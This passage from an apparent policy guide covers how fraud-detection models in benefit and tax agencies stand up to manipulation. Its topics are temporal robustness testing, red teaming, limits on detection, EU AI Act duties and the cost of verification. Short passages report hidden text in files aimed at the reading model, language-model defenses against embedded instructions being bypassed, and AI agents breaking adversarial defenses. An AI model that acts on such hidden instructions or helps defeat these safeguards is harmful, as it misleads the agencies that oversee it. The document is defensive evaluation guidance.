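The sample should include cases that the model classed as unremarkable, because an attack may be designed to produce that result. Staff also need to see the text that the software passed to the model, since a file can contain words that don't appear on the printed page.

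## How is robustness measured over time?

A robustness score at launch describes how one model handles one attack on cases from one period. By the second year, honest people's records have changed, the agency has probably retrained the model, and manipulators may be using methods that nobody tested. FraudBench can't measure the effect of any of these changes because it mixes records from different dates and its attacker never learns.

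The best long-run evidence comes from malware detectors, which are models trained to separate harmful software from ordinary apps. Researchers can test them on large collections of apps labelled by date, and some of the detectors are adversarially trained. Public agencies get a different kind of evidence from random checks of payments and tax returns. These checks cover decisions made by people and formulas as well as by models.

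### Four measures

The simplest test is to repeat the same attack at regular intervals. For the fraudulent cases from period *t*:

attack success(*t*) = flagged cases that escape once the attack alters them ÷ all cases flagged before the attack

recall under attack(*t*) = recall(*t*) × (1 − attack success(*t*))

Suppose the housing agency's model catches 80% of unaltered frauds at launch and the attack succeeds against 10% of those, so recall under attack is 72%. A year later, the model catches only 50% of unaltered frauds. The attack still succeeds against 10% of those, but recall under attack has fallen to 45%.

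To summarize a whole period in one number, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, introduced Area Under Time (AUT). If *f*(1) to *f*(*N*) are a model's scores at *N* evenly spaced dates, then

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2

A perfect model has an AUT of 1. AUT can be calculated from recall, but malware researchers usually use F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

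AUT doesn't show whether a model is getting better or worse. A model whose recall falls from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 has an AUT of 0.58, and so does one whose recall rises from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. An agency should therefore also look at the curve of recall over time.

A third measure is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) credits the definition to Lowd and Meek, who called it minimal adversarial cost:

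minimal adversarial cost = the lowest cost of any altered record that the model passes

The claimant in the first housing example scored 65, including 20 points for her new bank account and 10 for her short tenancy. Removing either would take her below the threshold of 60. If borrowing someone's older account costs $50 and getting a landlord to backdate the tenancy costs $200, her cheapest successful attack costs $50. The agency could raise that to $200 by checking who owns the account. But if someone then began selling forged leases, the cost would fall to $30, the price of a lease, without any change to the model.

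An agency could also use the minimum-profit rule from Kireev and colleagues to track the share of fraudulent claims that would be worth altering. But testers may miss a cheaper method, so the cheapest attack they find is only an upper limit on the true minimum cost.

The last measure is the time from a rule change to the first successful evasion. *"In vivo" spam filtering* argued that spammers would eventually get around any new filter, so it is useful to know how long they take. But an agency can only date the evasions it discovers. If it has found none after 18 months, either the rule has held or the agency has missed some evasions.

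### Testing a model on later cases

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training case is older than every test case.
- Within each test period, the harmful and harmless cases come from the same dates.
- Harmful cases are as common in the test as in real use.

Dates matter because malware comes in families of near-copies. If researchers split the apps into training and test sets at random, without regard to date, the training data will contain near-copies of apps in the test. The same would happen with false tax returns from one dishonest preparer. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a model can also do well just by recognizing old software.

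The share of harmful cases in the test data can greatly change a result. One detector had an F1 of 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware, which is realistic for Android phones, and 0.96 when 90% were.

Pendlebury and colleagues trained malware detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. DREBIN, the best-known detector, scored 0.91 when they mixed the years, but its AUT over the 24 months was 0.58. Another detector fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A neural network scored about the same as DREBIN in the mixed test. It did worse than DREBIN in the first few months but better over the two years, with an AUT of 0.64. An agency that planned to retrain often might therefore choose a different model from an agency that couldn't.

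Later studies found similar declines. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) trained a detector on a year of apps, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 859,000 apps from 2013 to 2025. One standard tree-based detector had an average F1 of 0.92 on apps from the same period as its training data, 0.40 on slightly later ones and 0.36 on much later ones. The standard deviations of the two later results were 0.32 and 0.24, so the decline depended heavily on the years chosen.

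A single AUT (area under time) score covers only one stretch of time, and a model may look good because little changed during it. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "temporal luck". An agency can reduce the role of luck by repeating the test from several starting dates.

Chow and colleagues also found that five detectors consistently did better on one dataset than on another from the same years, although both datasets followed the usual rules about dates and malware shares. One possible reason is that the easier dataset contained more obvious malware, since it required 15 antivirus detections to label a sample as malware, while the harder one required 4. A benefit agency that labels only its most blatant cases as fraud could overrate its model in the same way.

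### Do adversarially trained detectors age better?

On average they do, but only slightly. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Android detectors over three years, with and without adversarial training. The attack in the table is a program that learned its methods at the start and never updated them.

| | F1 over three years (AUT) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
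| Ordinary training, no updates | 0.267 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary training, monthly retraining | 0.498 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, monthly retraining on unaltered apps | 0.479 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, monthly retraining that includes newly altered apps | 0.490 | 0.6% |

The adversarially trained detectors started worse, with an average F1 of 0.748 in the first month against 0.804 for the ordinary ones. They did better on average over the three years, but only four of the seven detectors improved. Retraining on 400 newly labelled apps a month helped much more, raising the ordinary detectors' AUT by 0.231, compared with 0.028 for adversarial training.

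An attack success rate of 0.1% is low, but it covers only malware that the detectors would have caught in its original form. The same detectors had an average F1 below 0.3, which means they missed a lot of malware that nobody had altered for the test, raised many false alarms, or both.

Retraining also weakened the protection. When McFadden and colleagues updated the adversarially trained detectors with only unaltered apps, the old attack began working again, succeeding 19.4% of the time. Adding newly altered malware to each update almost entirely prevented this, with little effect on ordinary performance. An agency that adversarially trains a model once and then retrains it without altered examples could lose much of the benefit without noticing.

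New attack methods did far more damage. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against half of the program changes in their collection. An attacker limited to those changes succeeded 8.7% of the time. One who could use the whole collection succeeded 91.3% of the time, a weakness that a test repeating only the old attack would have missed.

A competition result also suggests that better resistance to manipulation does not necessarily mean better performance over time. *DeepTrust*, which combined adversarially trained networks, won for resistance to altered records. It still caught 19.9% of malware after the strongest attack, while DREBIN caught none. But on new apps from 2020 to 2022, its AUT was 0.782, slightly below DREBIN's 0.793.

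In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) updated a Windows malware detector each month with 500 newly labelled programs and tested it on programs from the following month. An attack on the detector's numerical input always succeeded against the undefended version. Adversarial training against this attack cut its success rate to as little as 3.2%, but gave no consistent protection against a second attack that rewrote the malware, and training against the second attack gave none against the first.

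The size of the changes also mattered. One defense trained on small changes let through 70% of attacks that were allowed four times as much change. After training with the larger limit, it let through 9%.

Li and colleagues compared nine versions of a detector by attacking only malware that all nine had already caught. Otherwise, a weak detector that caught only the most obvious malware could have seemed more robust than a good one. But this restriction left as few as 54 programs in some tests, and those were the easiest to recognize. An agency that compares this year's model with last year's faces the same choice between a fair comparison and a larger set of cases that includes harder ones.

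### From malware to benefit claims

The test design should work for any agency whose cases change over time. *LAMDA* (2025) attributes changes in Android data mainly to malware authors, but also to developers' habits and operating system updates. Benefit records also change when rents rise or an agency redesigns its form. Testing on later claims captures both manipulation and these ordinary changes, but doesn't separate them.

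An agency testing how a model would have done in the past has to train it only on claims and labels that were available at the time. If investigators didn't confirm a fraud from 2024 until 2026, a test of how the model would have done in 2025 can't use that label for training.

The malware percentages are a poor guide to how fast a public model will decline. In the data Li and colleagues used, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families were new. Claimants may change their methods more slowly, though a dishonest tax preparer can change hundreds of returns at once. Malware is also probably more common among apps than fraud is among benefit claims, so the same number of false alarms has a different effect on F1.

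The biggest difference between malware detection and benefit decisions is how easily labels can be obtained. Malware researchers can label almost any app by running it through dozens of antivirus programs, although Pendlebury and colleagues note that the results take about a year to stabilize. A benefit agency has no comparable source of labels, so it can't calculate recall, F1 or AUT without random audits.

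### When catches fall from 1,000 to 700

Many agencies instead report how many frauds they caught, which can be very misleading. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and its model caught 1,000 frauds last year but only 700 this year. At least two explanations fit:

| | Last year | This year, if fraud fell | This year, if recall fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
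| Caught | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 35% |

The agency would catch the same 700 fraudulent claims whether fraud fell from 2% of claims to 1.4% or the model's recall fell. A drop in fraud may mean the model is deterring people, while a drop in recall means people are learning to get around it.

A random audit of the claims that the model passed can help to show whether fraud or recall fell. If we assume no false selections, the model passed 99,300 claims. Missed frauds make up 0.70% of those if fraud fell, and 1.31% if recall fell.

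| Passed claims audited | Frauds expected if fraud fell | Estimated recall | Frauds expected if recall fell | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14 | 38% to 65% | 26 | 27% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 44% to 56% | 131 | 31% to 39% |

*The recall estimates are approximate 95% confidence intervals if the audit finds the expected number of frauds.*

With 2,000 audits, the two ranges overlap. If the agency took 20 or more frauds as a sign that recall had fallen, it would reach the wrong conclusion a little under 10% of the time, whichever explanation was true. With 10,000 audits, the ranges are clearly separate, but the agency would have to audit fourteen times as many claims as the model flagged, and nearly all of the audited claims would be honest.

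The agency would also need an audit from last year to know that recall had been 50%. It could save some work by sampling more heavily from claims that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this. But it would still have to check some claims with very low scores, since those of successful manipulators may be among them.

Auditors can also distort the results. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on a model's risk score or look for familiar kinds of fraud. If auditors see a low score on a claim, they may examine it less carefully and miss the frauds that the audit is supposed to find. Hiding the score from them would be a simple precaution.

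### Random audits in practice

The IRS has run random audits of individual tax returns under its National Research Program since the early 2000s. It samples some kinds of return more heavily than others and weights the results to represent all filers. The agency uses these results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to update the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits.

These audits are too slow to warn the IRS of a new trick. The IRS published its estimates for the 2014 to 2016 tax years in October 2022. Auditors also miss some cash income and offshore accounts that leave little trace, so the IRS raises its estimates to account for what they probably didn't find. The audits measure underreported tax, so they don't show what share of stolen-identity returns the filters catch.

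Staff losses could make long-term measurement harder. GAO reports that the IRS's research group lost 63 employees in 2025 who had worked at least part-time on AI. The IRS's June 2025 inventory also gave no expected benefit to the agency for more than a quarter of its 126 AI projects, which makes it hard to judge later whether those systems still work.

Other federal programs estimate their improper payments, typically by checking a random sample and scaling up the errors. GAO (2026) put the total for fiscal 2025 at $186 billion, up $24 billion from the year before. Much of the increase came from programs that had reported no estimate in 2024, so it doesn't show that controls got worse. The total leaves out some programs at high risk of errors, including Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which gives cash to poor families.

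Errors in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, also contributed to the increase. The health department blamed problems with rechecking people's eligibility and screening providers as pandemic rules ended. Manipulation might account for some of these errors, but the total doesn't separate it from administrative failures. Medicaid reviews only about a third of the states each year, so a new scheme in one state could take up to three years to appear in the figures.

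Improper payments differ from fraud. Reviewers can count a correct payment as improper because a document is missing, and they may pass a false claim supported by convincing forgeries. To measure manipulation, an agency would need auditors to confirm the facts with employers, landlords or banks, which takes longer and costs more than checking the file.

### Attacking the system on purpose

A red team is a group of people who try to defeat a system with its owner's permission. *Wild Patterns* (2017) recommends that designers of machine learning systems identify likely threats, simulate the attacks, add defenses and repeat the process before launch. An agency can continue this process after launch.

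Public bodies ran exercises like this long before they used machine learning. In 2014, GAO investigators applied for subsidized health insurance through the federal marketplace in the names of 12 invented people, and 11 got coverage. The test covered the whole application process, including identity checks and document reviews, rather than a trained model. Testing the whole process is useful because a manipulator can exploit a failure in any part of it.

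Red teams can supply some measures that random audits can't. A team can start the day after a rule change and record how long it takes to get a false claim through, how many attempts it needs and how much it spends. It can also try methods that real claimants haven't discovered yet. The malware results suggest that the team should both repeat an old set of attacks, so that the agency can compare years, and invent new ones.

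A red team can't show how common a method is, and its failed attempts are weak evidence of safety. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Testers may also lack help that real manipulators have, such as a cooperative landlord or a friend inside the agency. In Colombia, testers posing as applicants would have learned little about officials who could rewrite the answers.

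The agency should stop any payments on the invented test claims, keep those claims out of the model's training data, and make sure that testing doesn't delay real claimants.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, a system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and evasion. If it keeps learning in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. This could apply to the housing agency if its model kept learning from missed frauds recorded as legitimate.

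The article sets no minimum score and no schedule for repeating tests. An agency or its supplier could probably meet it with several of the measures above, but it doesn't require any particular one. In the instructions for use, however, suppliers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it.

Under the Act, high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The Act doesn't treat a system as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so a hand-written points system would generally fall outside it. Some tax filters may not count as high-risk, because the Act doesn't class systems used in tax authorities' administrative proceedings as law enforcement.

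These requirements were due to apply to benefit systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems that public authorities use before the requirements take effect generally have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless they undergo significant design changes before then.

It is also unclear how much of the manipulation in public programs Article 15 covers. Its security requirement concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That phrase clearly covers a thief with a stolen identity, but it may not cover a claimant who is entitled to apply and names her oldest bank account.

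## What can no amount of training fix?

An agency that tests its model long enough will find weaknesses. It can remove some by training the model differently, but others will remain because some fraudulent claims look exactly like honest ones.

Most of the evidence on training methods comes from laboratory tests on image classifiers, but the mathematical limits apply to any decision algorithm, including a points system that officials wrote by hand.

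### Defenses that failed once attackers adapted

Adversarial training doesn't penalize a model's weakness to changes left out of training. It can even create such a weakness by shifting weight onto fields that the assumed attacker couldn't alter. This helps explain why the malware detectors described earlier mostly failed against unfamiliar program changes.

Many defenses have done worse than adversarial training. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had accepted. Seven only obscured the gradient, and the researchers still found harmful changes by other means. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen newer defenses they tested. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which recounts this history, notes that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but that its protection doesn't carry over to other kinds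 of attack. In an early version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty published defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective.

Recent defenses have also proved weaker than first reported. One gives an image classifier a decoy for each real class and trains it to put altered images there, and software then converts the decoy back into the correct answer. Standard attacks push an image out of its true class, but it tends to land in the decoy, so they do no harm. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote an attack that avoids both the true class and its decoy, which cut the defense's measured robustness from 58.61% to 29.52%. Defenses for language models, including those against embedded instructions, have a similar record. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12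 recent defenses, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks.

Adapting an attack to a new defense used to take an expert. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it. The strongest group of AI agents broke 37% of the defenses in real research code and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Current models would probably do better than those 2025 models.

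This record may make defenses look worse than they would be in a benefit office. Attackers in these tests often know everything about the model, while a typical claimant knows little and gets one attempt a year. Researchers also have less reason to publish attacks that failed.

An average robustness score can hide very weak cases. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) mislabeled 1% of a model's training images, choosing ones close to the boundary between two classes. After adversarial training, a small change to the image restored the right answer for 91% of the images the model had learned to mislabel, while attacks on ordinary images succeeded 37% of the time. The test's design explains part of this gap, since a mislabeled image near a boundary should be easy to push back. Still, an agency that looks only at the average wouldn't know which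 of its cases are this fragile.

### A limit that applies to every detector

Suppose the housing agency knows only the age of each claimant's bank account.

| Age of account | Honest claims | Fraudulent claims |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | 20% |
| 3 months to 2 years | 30% | 30% |
| Over 2 years | 60% | 50% |

The total variation distance measures how different the two groups' records are, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all. It is the largest gap between the share of fraudulent claims and the share of honest claims that fall into any one set of records. Here the gap is largest for new accounts, so the distance is 20% − 10% = 0.1.

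A detector's recall can't exceed its false-alarm rate, the share of honest claims it flags, by more than this distance. To prove it, let *P*(*A*) be the share of fraudulent claims in a set of records *A*, and *Q*(*A*) the share of honest claims in it. The distance is the largest value of *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) over all possible sets. Every detector flags some set of records, *F*, so

recall − false-alarm rate = *P*(*F*) − *Q*(*F*) ≤ distance

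because *F* is one of the sets over which we took the maximum. A detector that flags some records at random is an average of detectors that don't, so the limit holds for it too. Unlike the difficulty of computing the best strategic rule, this limit has nothing to do with computing power.

If the distance between honest and fraudulent claimants is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, recall is at most 11%. Among its 10,000 claims, the agency would flag about 100 honest people and catch at most five or six of the 50 frauds. To catch 40 frauds, it would have to flag at least 70% of honest claimants, or nearly 7,000 people. The earlier model caught 40 with only 200 false selections, so it must have used fields on which the two groups were at least 0.78 apart.

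The agency may not be able to catch even 11% of the frauds. In the table, it can keep its false-alarm rate at 1% by flagging one new account in ten, but this catches only 2% of the frauds. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that a detector can reach the limit exactly by flagging every record that is more common among fraudsters than among honest people. Here that means flagging all the new accounts, which gives a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

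Manipulation shrinks the distance between the two columns. If half of the fraudsters with new accounts name accounts more than two years old instead, the fraudulent column becomes 10%, 30% and 60%, the same as the honest one. Only one fraudster in ten has changed anything, but any detector that relies on account age will now flag fraudsters at the same rate as honest people.

Imitation causes the same problem for text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) calculates that catching 90% of machine-written text with a 1% false-alarm rate requires a distance of at least 0.89 between machine and human writing. It also finds that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, wrote text statistically closer to human writing. With each new model, an agency may find it harder to recognize machine-written appeals by their style.

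### More information instead of more training

Training can bring a model closer to the limit but can't raise it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) points out that the limit covers everything a detector receives, including any reference records. To raise the limit, an agency needs new information about each case.

Many weak signals can add up if they are independent. Suppose a feature appears in 55% of fraudulent claims and 45% of honest ones, which gives a distance of 0.1. Ten independent features like this give a distance of about 0.24, and a hundred give about 0.68. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* proves that the distance approaches 1 as independent observations accumulate, unless the two groups are identical.

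The paper's example is a social media account with many posts. A benefit claim has far fewer fields, and they aren't independent, since someone who has just moved may also have a new job and a new bank account. A fraudster could also change several fields at once. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) found that a shortage of evidence can matter more than the detection method. The typical user in its data had received only two ratings from other users, which limited every detector.

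An agency can't easily tell whether it has reached the limit. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that if a classifier has accuracy *a* on equal numbers from each group, the distance between the groups is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 80% therefore proves the distance is at least 0.6, but an accuracy of 55% doesn't prove it is small, because a better classifier might exist.

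### Honest people who resemble fraudsters

The distance from the fraudsters may be much smaller for some groups of honest people than for others. Garland studied this in universities that screen essays for AI writing, but the argument also applies to benefit claims. If we apply the proof to one group of honest people, the share of that group wrongly flagged must be at least the detector's recall minus the distance between that group and the fraudsters.

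Suppose 10% of honest claimants are new to the area, and their records are 0.05 away from those of fraudsters. A model that catches 80% of fraud must flag at least 75% of these newcomers, or about 750 people. If the agency refused to flag more than 1% of newcomers, it could catch at most 6% of fraud.

The percentages and distance come from Garland's illustrations, and nobody has measured the real values for benefit claims or student essays. Garland proposes collecting more evidence, such as drafts or an oral exam, because a better detector can't remove the conflict.

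### Does robustness have to reduce accuracy?

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a model's errors under attack into ordinary errors, which it makes even when nobody alters the case, and boundary errors, which it makes only after someone does. If the housing model misses 10 of the 50 frauds, and another 20 can escape by switching accounts, it has 10 ordinary errors and 20 boundary errors. Adversarial training is meant to reduce boundary errors but may add ordinary ones.

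Sometimes no model can avoid a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this with an artificial example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One strong field indicates the right answer 95% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Many weak fields each lean slightly toward the right answer, and together they are almost always right. But the attacker can make all the weak fields lean toward the wrong answer by shifting each one a little.

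A model that uses only the strong field is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. A model that is right 99% of the time must also use the weak fields. The strong field is wrong in 5% of cases, so to keep its total error to 1%, the model must follow the weak fields instead in at least four-fifths of them. An attacker can alter the weak fields to create the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases, where the strong field is right. The model will again follow the weak fields at least four-fifths of the time, and will now be wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 95% × 20% = 19%.

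A benefit model that combines dozens of weak predictors from self-reported fields could have the same problem. It would perform very well on old claims but fail once people learned which answers to change.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears if the two classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, consider a case where records from different classes are at least 2*r* apart and an attacker can move a record by less than *r*. A classifier that puts each record in the nearest class is always right, because an altered record is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from any other.

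Yang and colleagues measured four image datasets and found that, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images, the gaps between classes were at least three times the largest change that attacks usually make. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) shows how to calculate the lowest error any classifier could achieve against an attacker who can alter records. According to Yang and colleagues, such calculations give an unavoidable error of zero for standard images and ordinary attacks. The accuracy adversarial training loses on those images therefore results from flaws in present methods, and better ones might recover it.

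A false benefit claim can match an honest one in every field the agency sees, and training cannot teach a model to tell the two apart. Poor data may also worsen the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) found that adversarial training reduced accuracy slightly on high-quality data but much more on low-quality data, and an agency's old claims usually include some undetected fraud labeled as honest.

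### Who moves last

In most robustness tests, the attacker looks for a way around a finished model. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) let both sides adapt in *Adversarial Markov Games*. The attacker could send up to 5,000 altered images to an image classifier, but saw only the class it returned for each. The defense detected images similar to earlier suspicious ones and returned the second most likely class for them instead of the most likely. A fixed defense used a preset similarity threshold, while an adaptive one learned the threshold.

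The table shows how often two attack methods, called HSJA and BAGS, succeeded.

| Attack | Defense | HSJA | BAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 100% | 5% |
| Adaptive | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed | 7% | 0% |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 85% | 93% |
| Adaptive | Trained, then fixed | 2% | 30% |
| Trained, then fixed | Adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive at the same time | 23% | 5% |

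*The last row gives the attacker's best results.*

A fixed defense appeared to work very well until the attacker adapted to it. The side that adapted last usually improved its results, although the trained defense held up well against the HSJA attack even after the defense stopped learning. Adversarial training alone was much less effective. HSJA still succeeded every time, although it had to change the images more, an effect Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call "a tax on the attacker".

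A benefit agency couldn't copy the active defense, because it can't deliberately give a claimant the wrong decision. Few claimants could submit thousands of test cases, but a tax preparer with hundreds of clients could learn in a similar way. An agency could look for groups of similar returns.

Moving last helps only someone who can see what the other side has done. Suppose the agency can verify either the bank account or the lease on each claim, but not both, and a fraudster can convincingly fake only one of them. If the agency always verifies the account, he fakes the account and always gets through. If it tosses a coin for each claim, it catches him half the time whichever one he fakes, even if he knows about the coin.

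Randomness inside a model gives weaker protection when attackers lose nothing by trying repeatedly. An attacker who submits the same record 100 times and averages the scores reduces independent random noise to a tenth of its original size. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) likewise observes that randomized defenses mainly add variance, which adaptive attackers can reduce by averaging. Random checks are more useful when every attempt is a real claim and the fraudster loses something by making it.

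### Making fraud unprofitable

A defense doesn't have to stop every false claim if it can make them unprofitable. Let *V* be the payout, *c* the cost of an attempt, *F* the penalty for getting caught, and *q* the share of attempts that pass. The fraudster's average profit is

*qV* − (1 − *q*)*F* − *c*

so fraud pays if *q* is greater than (*c* + *F*)/(*V* + *F*).

With a payout of $3,000, a cost of $50 per attempt and no penalty, fraud is profitable unless fewer than 1.7% of attempts succeed. If the agency stops 95% of attempts, the fraudster still makes an average profit of $100 per attempt. If verification raises the cost to $600, the break-even success rate rises to 20%, and a fraudster facing the same 95% stop rate loses an average of $450 per attempt.

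The cost also determines how good the detector has to be. The last column of this table uses the total variation limit.

| Cost per attempt | Break-even pass rate | Recall needed | Distance needed with a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.17% | 99.8% | 0.99 |
| $50 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0.97 |
| $600 | 20% | 80% | 0.79 |

A detector that misses a fifth of frauds is good enough when a false claim costs $600 to make, but the detector has to be almost perfect if a language model cuts that cost from $50 to $5.

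Penalties can help too, at least against people who expect to pay them. A $1,000 penalty would raise the break-even rate for a $50 attempt from 1.7% to 26%.

These figures depend on the attacker's cost, which is hard to measure. Vorobeychik notes that most research uses highly stylized costs because the real constraints on attackers are difficult to model. The cost of discovering a trick may also matter less when the trick can be reused. A group that spends $10,000 finding one and uses it on 1,000 claims adds only $10 to the cost of each.

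### What verification costs honest applicants

Verified data from third parties can help in two ways. An employer's report increases the distance between honest and fraudulent records, and a fraudster has to bribe or deceive the employer to change the report. Honest claimants may not have to do anything. The main drawback is that the data may not exist or, like the pension reports that the IRS receives, may arrive too late.

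Third parties also need a reason to report accurately. Ni and colleagues simulated banks sharing information about money laundering. Compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible outcome for society, barely more than the 54% with no sharing. Banks had an incentive to understate risks, since reporting them could lead to costly investigations. A scheme that rewarded accurate reports achieved 87%.

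Identity checks raise the cost of every attempt only if every claimant has to pass one. If the agency asks for identification only when a claim looks suspicious, a fraudster can abandon that claim and spend $50 to file another. Selective checks still reduce the share of false claims that pass.

Checking everyone can cost honest people more than the fraud costs the agency. Suppose a check takes each of the 9,950 honest claimants two hours, and their time is worth $20 an hour. The checks would cost them $398,000 in total, while 50 false claims of $3,000 each would cost the agency $150,000. If 1% of honest claimants give up, about 100 people also lose $3,000 each. People without a passport, a smartphone or a settled address would probably be more likely to give up.

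The check might still be worthwhile, because fraud that earns $100 per attempt will probably grow beyond 50 claims. It would have to prevent about 133 false payments to make up for the claimants' time alone. It would do little about people who claim in their own names and lie about their earnings.

Payment delays give the agency time to receive an employer's report or hear from a victim of identity theft, so fewer false claims pass. They don't make a false claim more expensive to file. If no new information arrives during the delay, honest people wait without the delay stopping any false claims. Someone who borrows $3,000 at 30% a year to cover a month's delay pays about $74 in interest, and a tenant who can't borrow might lose her home.

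The agency could reduce this harm by paying in full at once when third-party data already confirm a claim, and by paying part of the money at once on other claims. But if a false claim costs only $50 to file, any unchecked advance above $50 makes fraud profitable, even if the agency later catches every false claim. If an identity check raises that cost to $600, the agency could advance $500 and a fraudster would still lose $100 on each claim that received only the advance. He would profit only if more than 4% of his claims also received the remaining $2,500.
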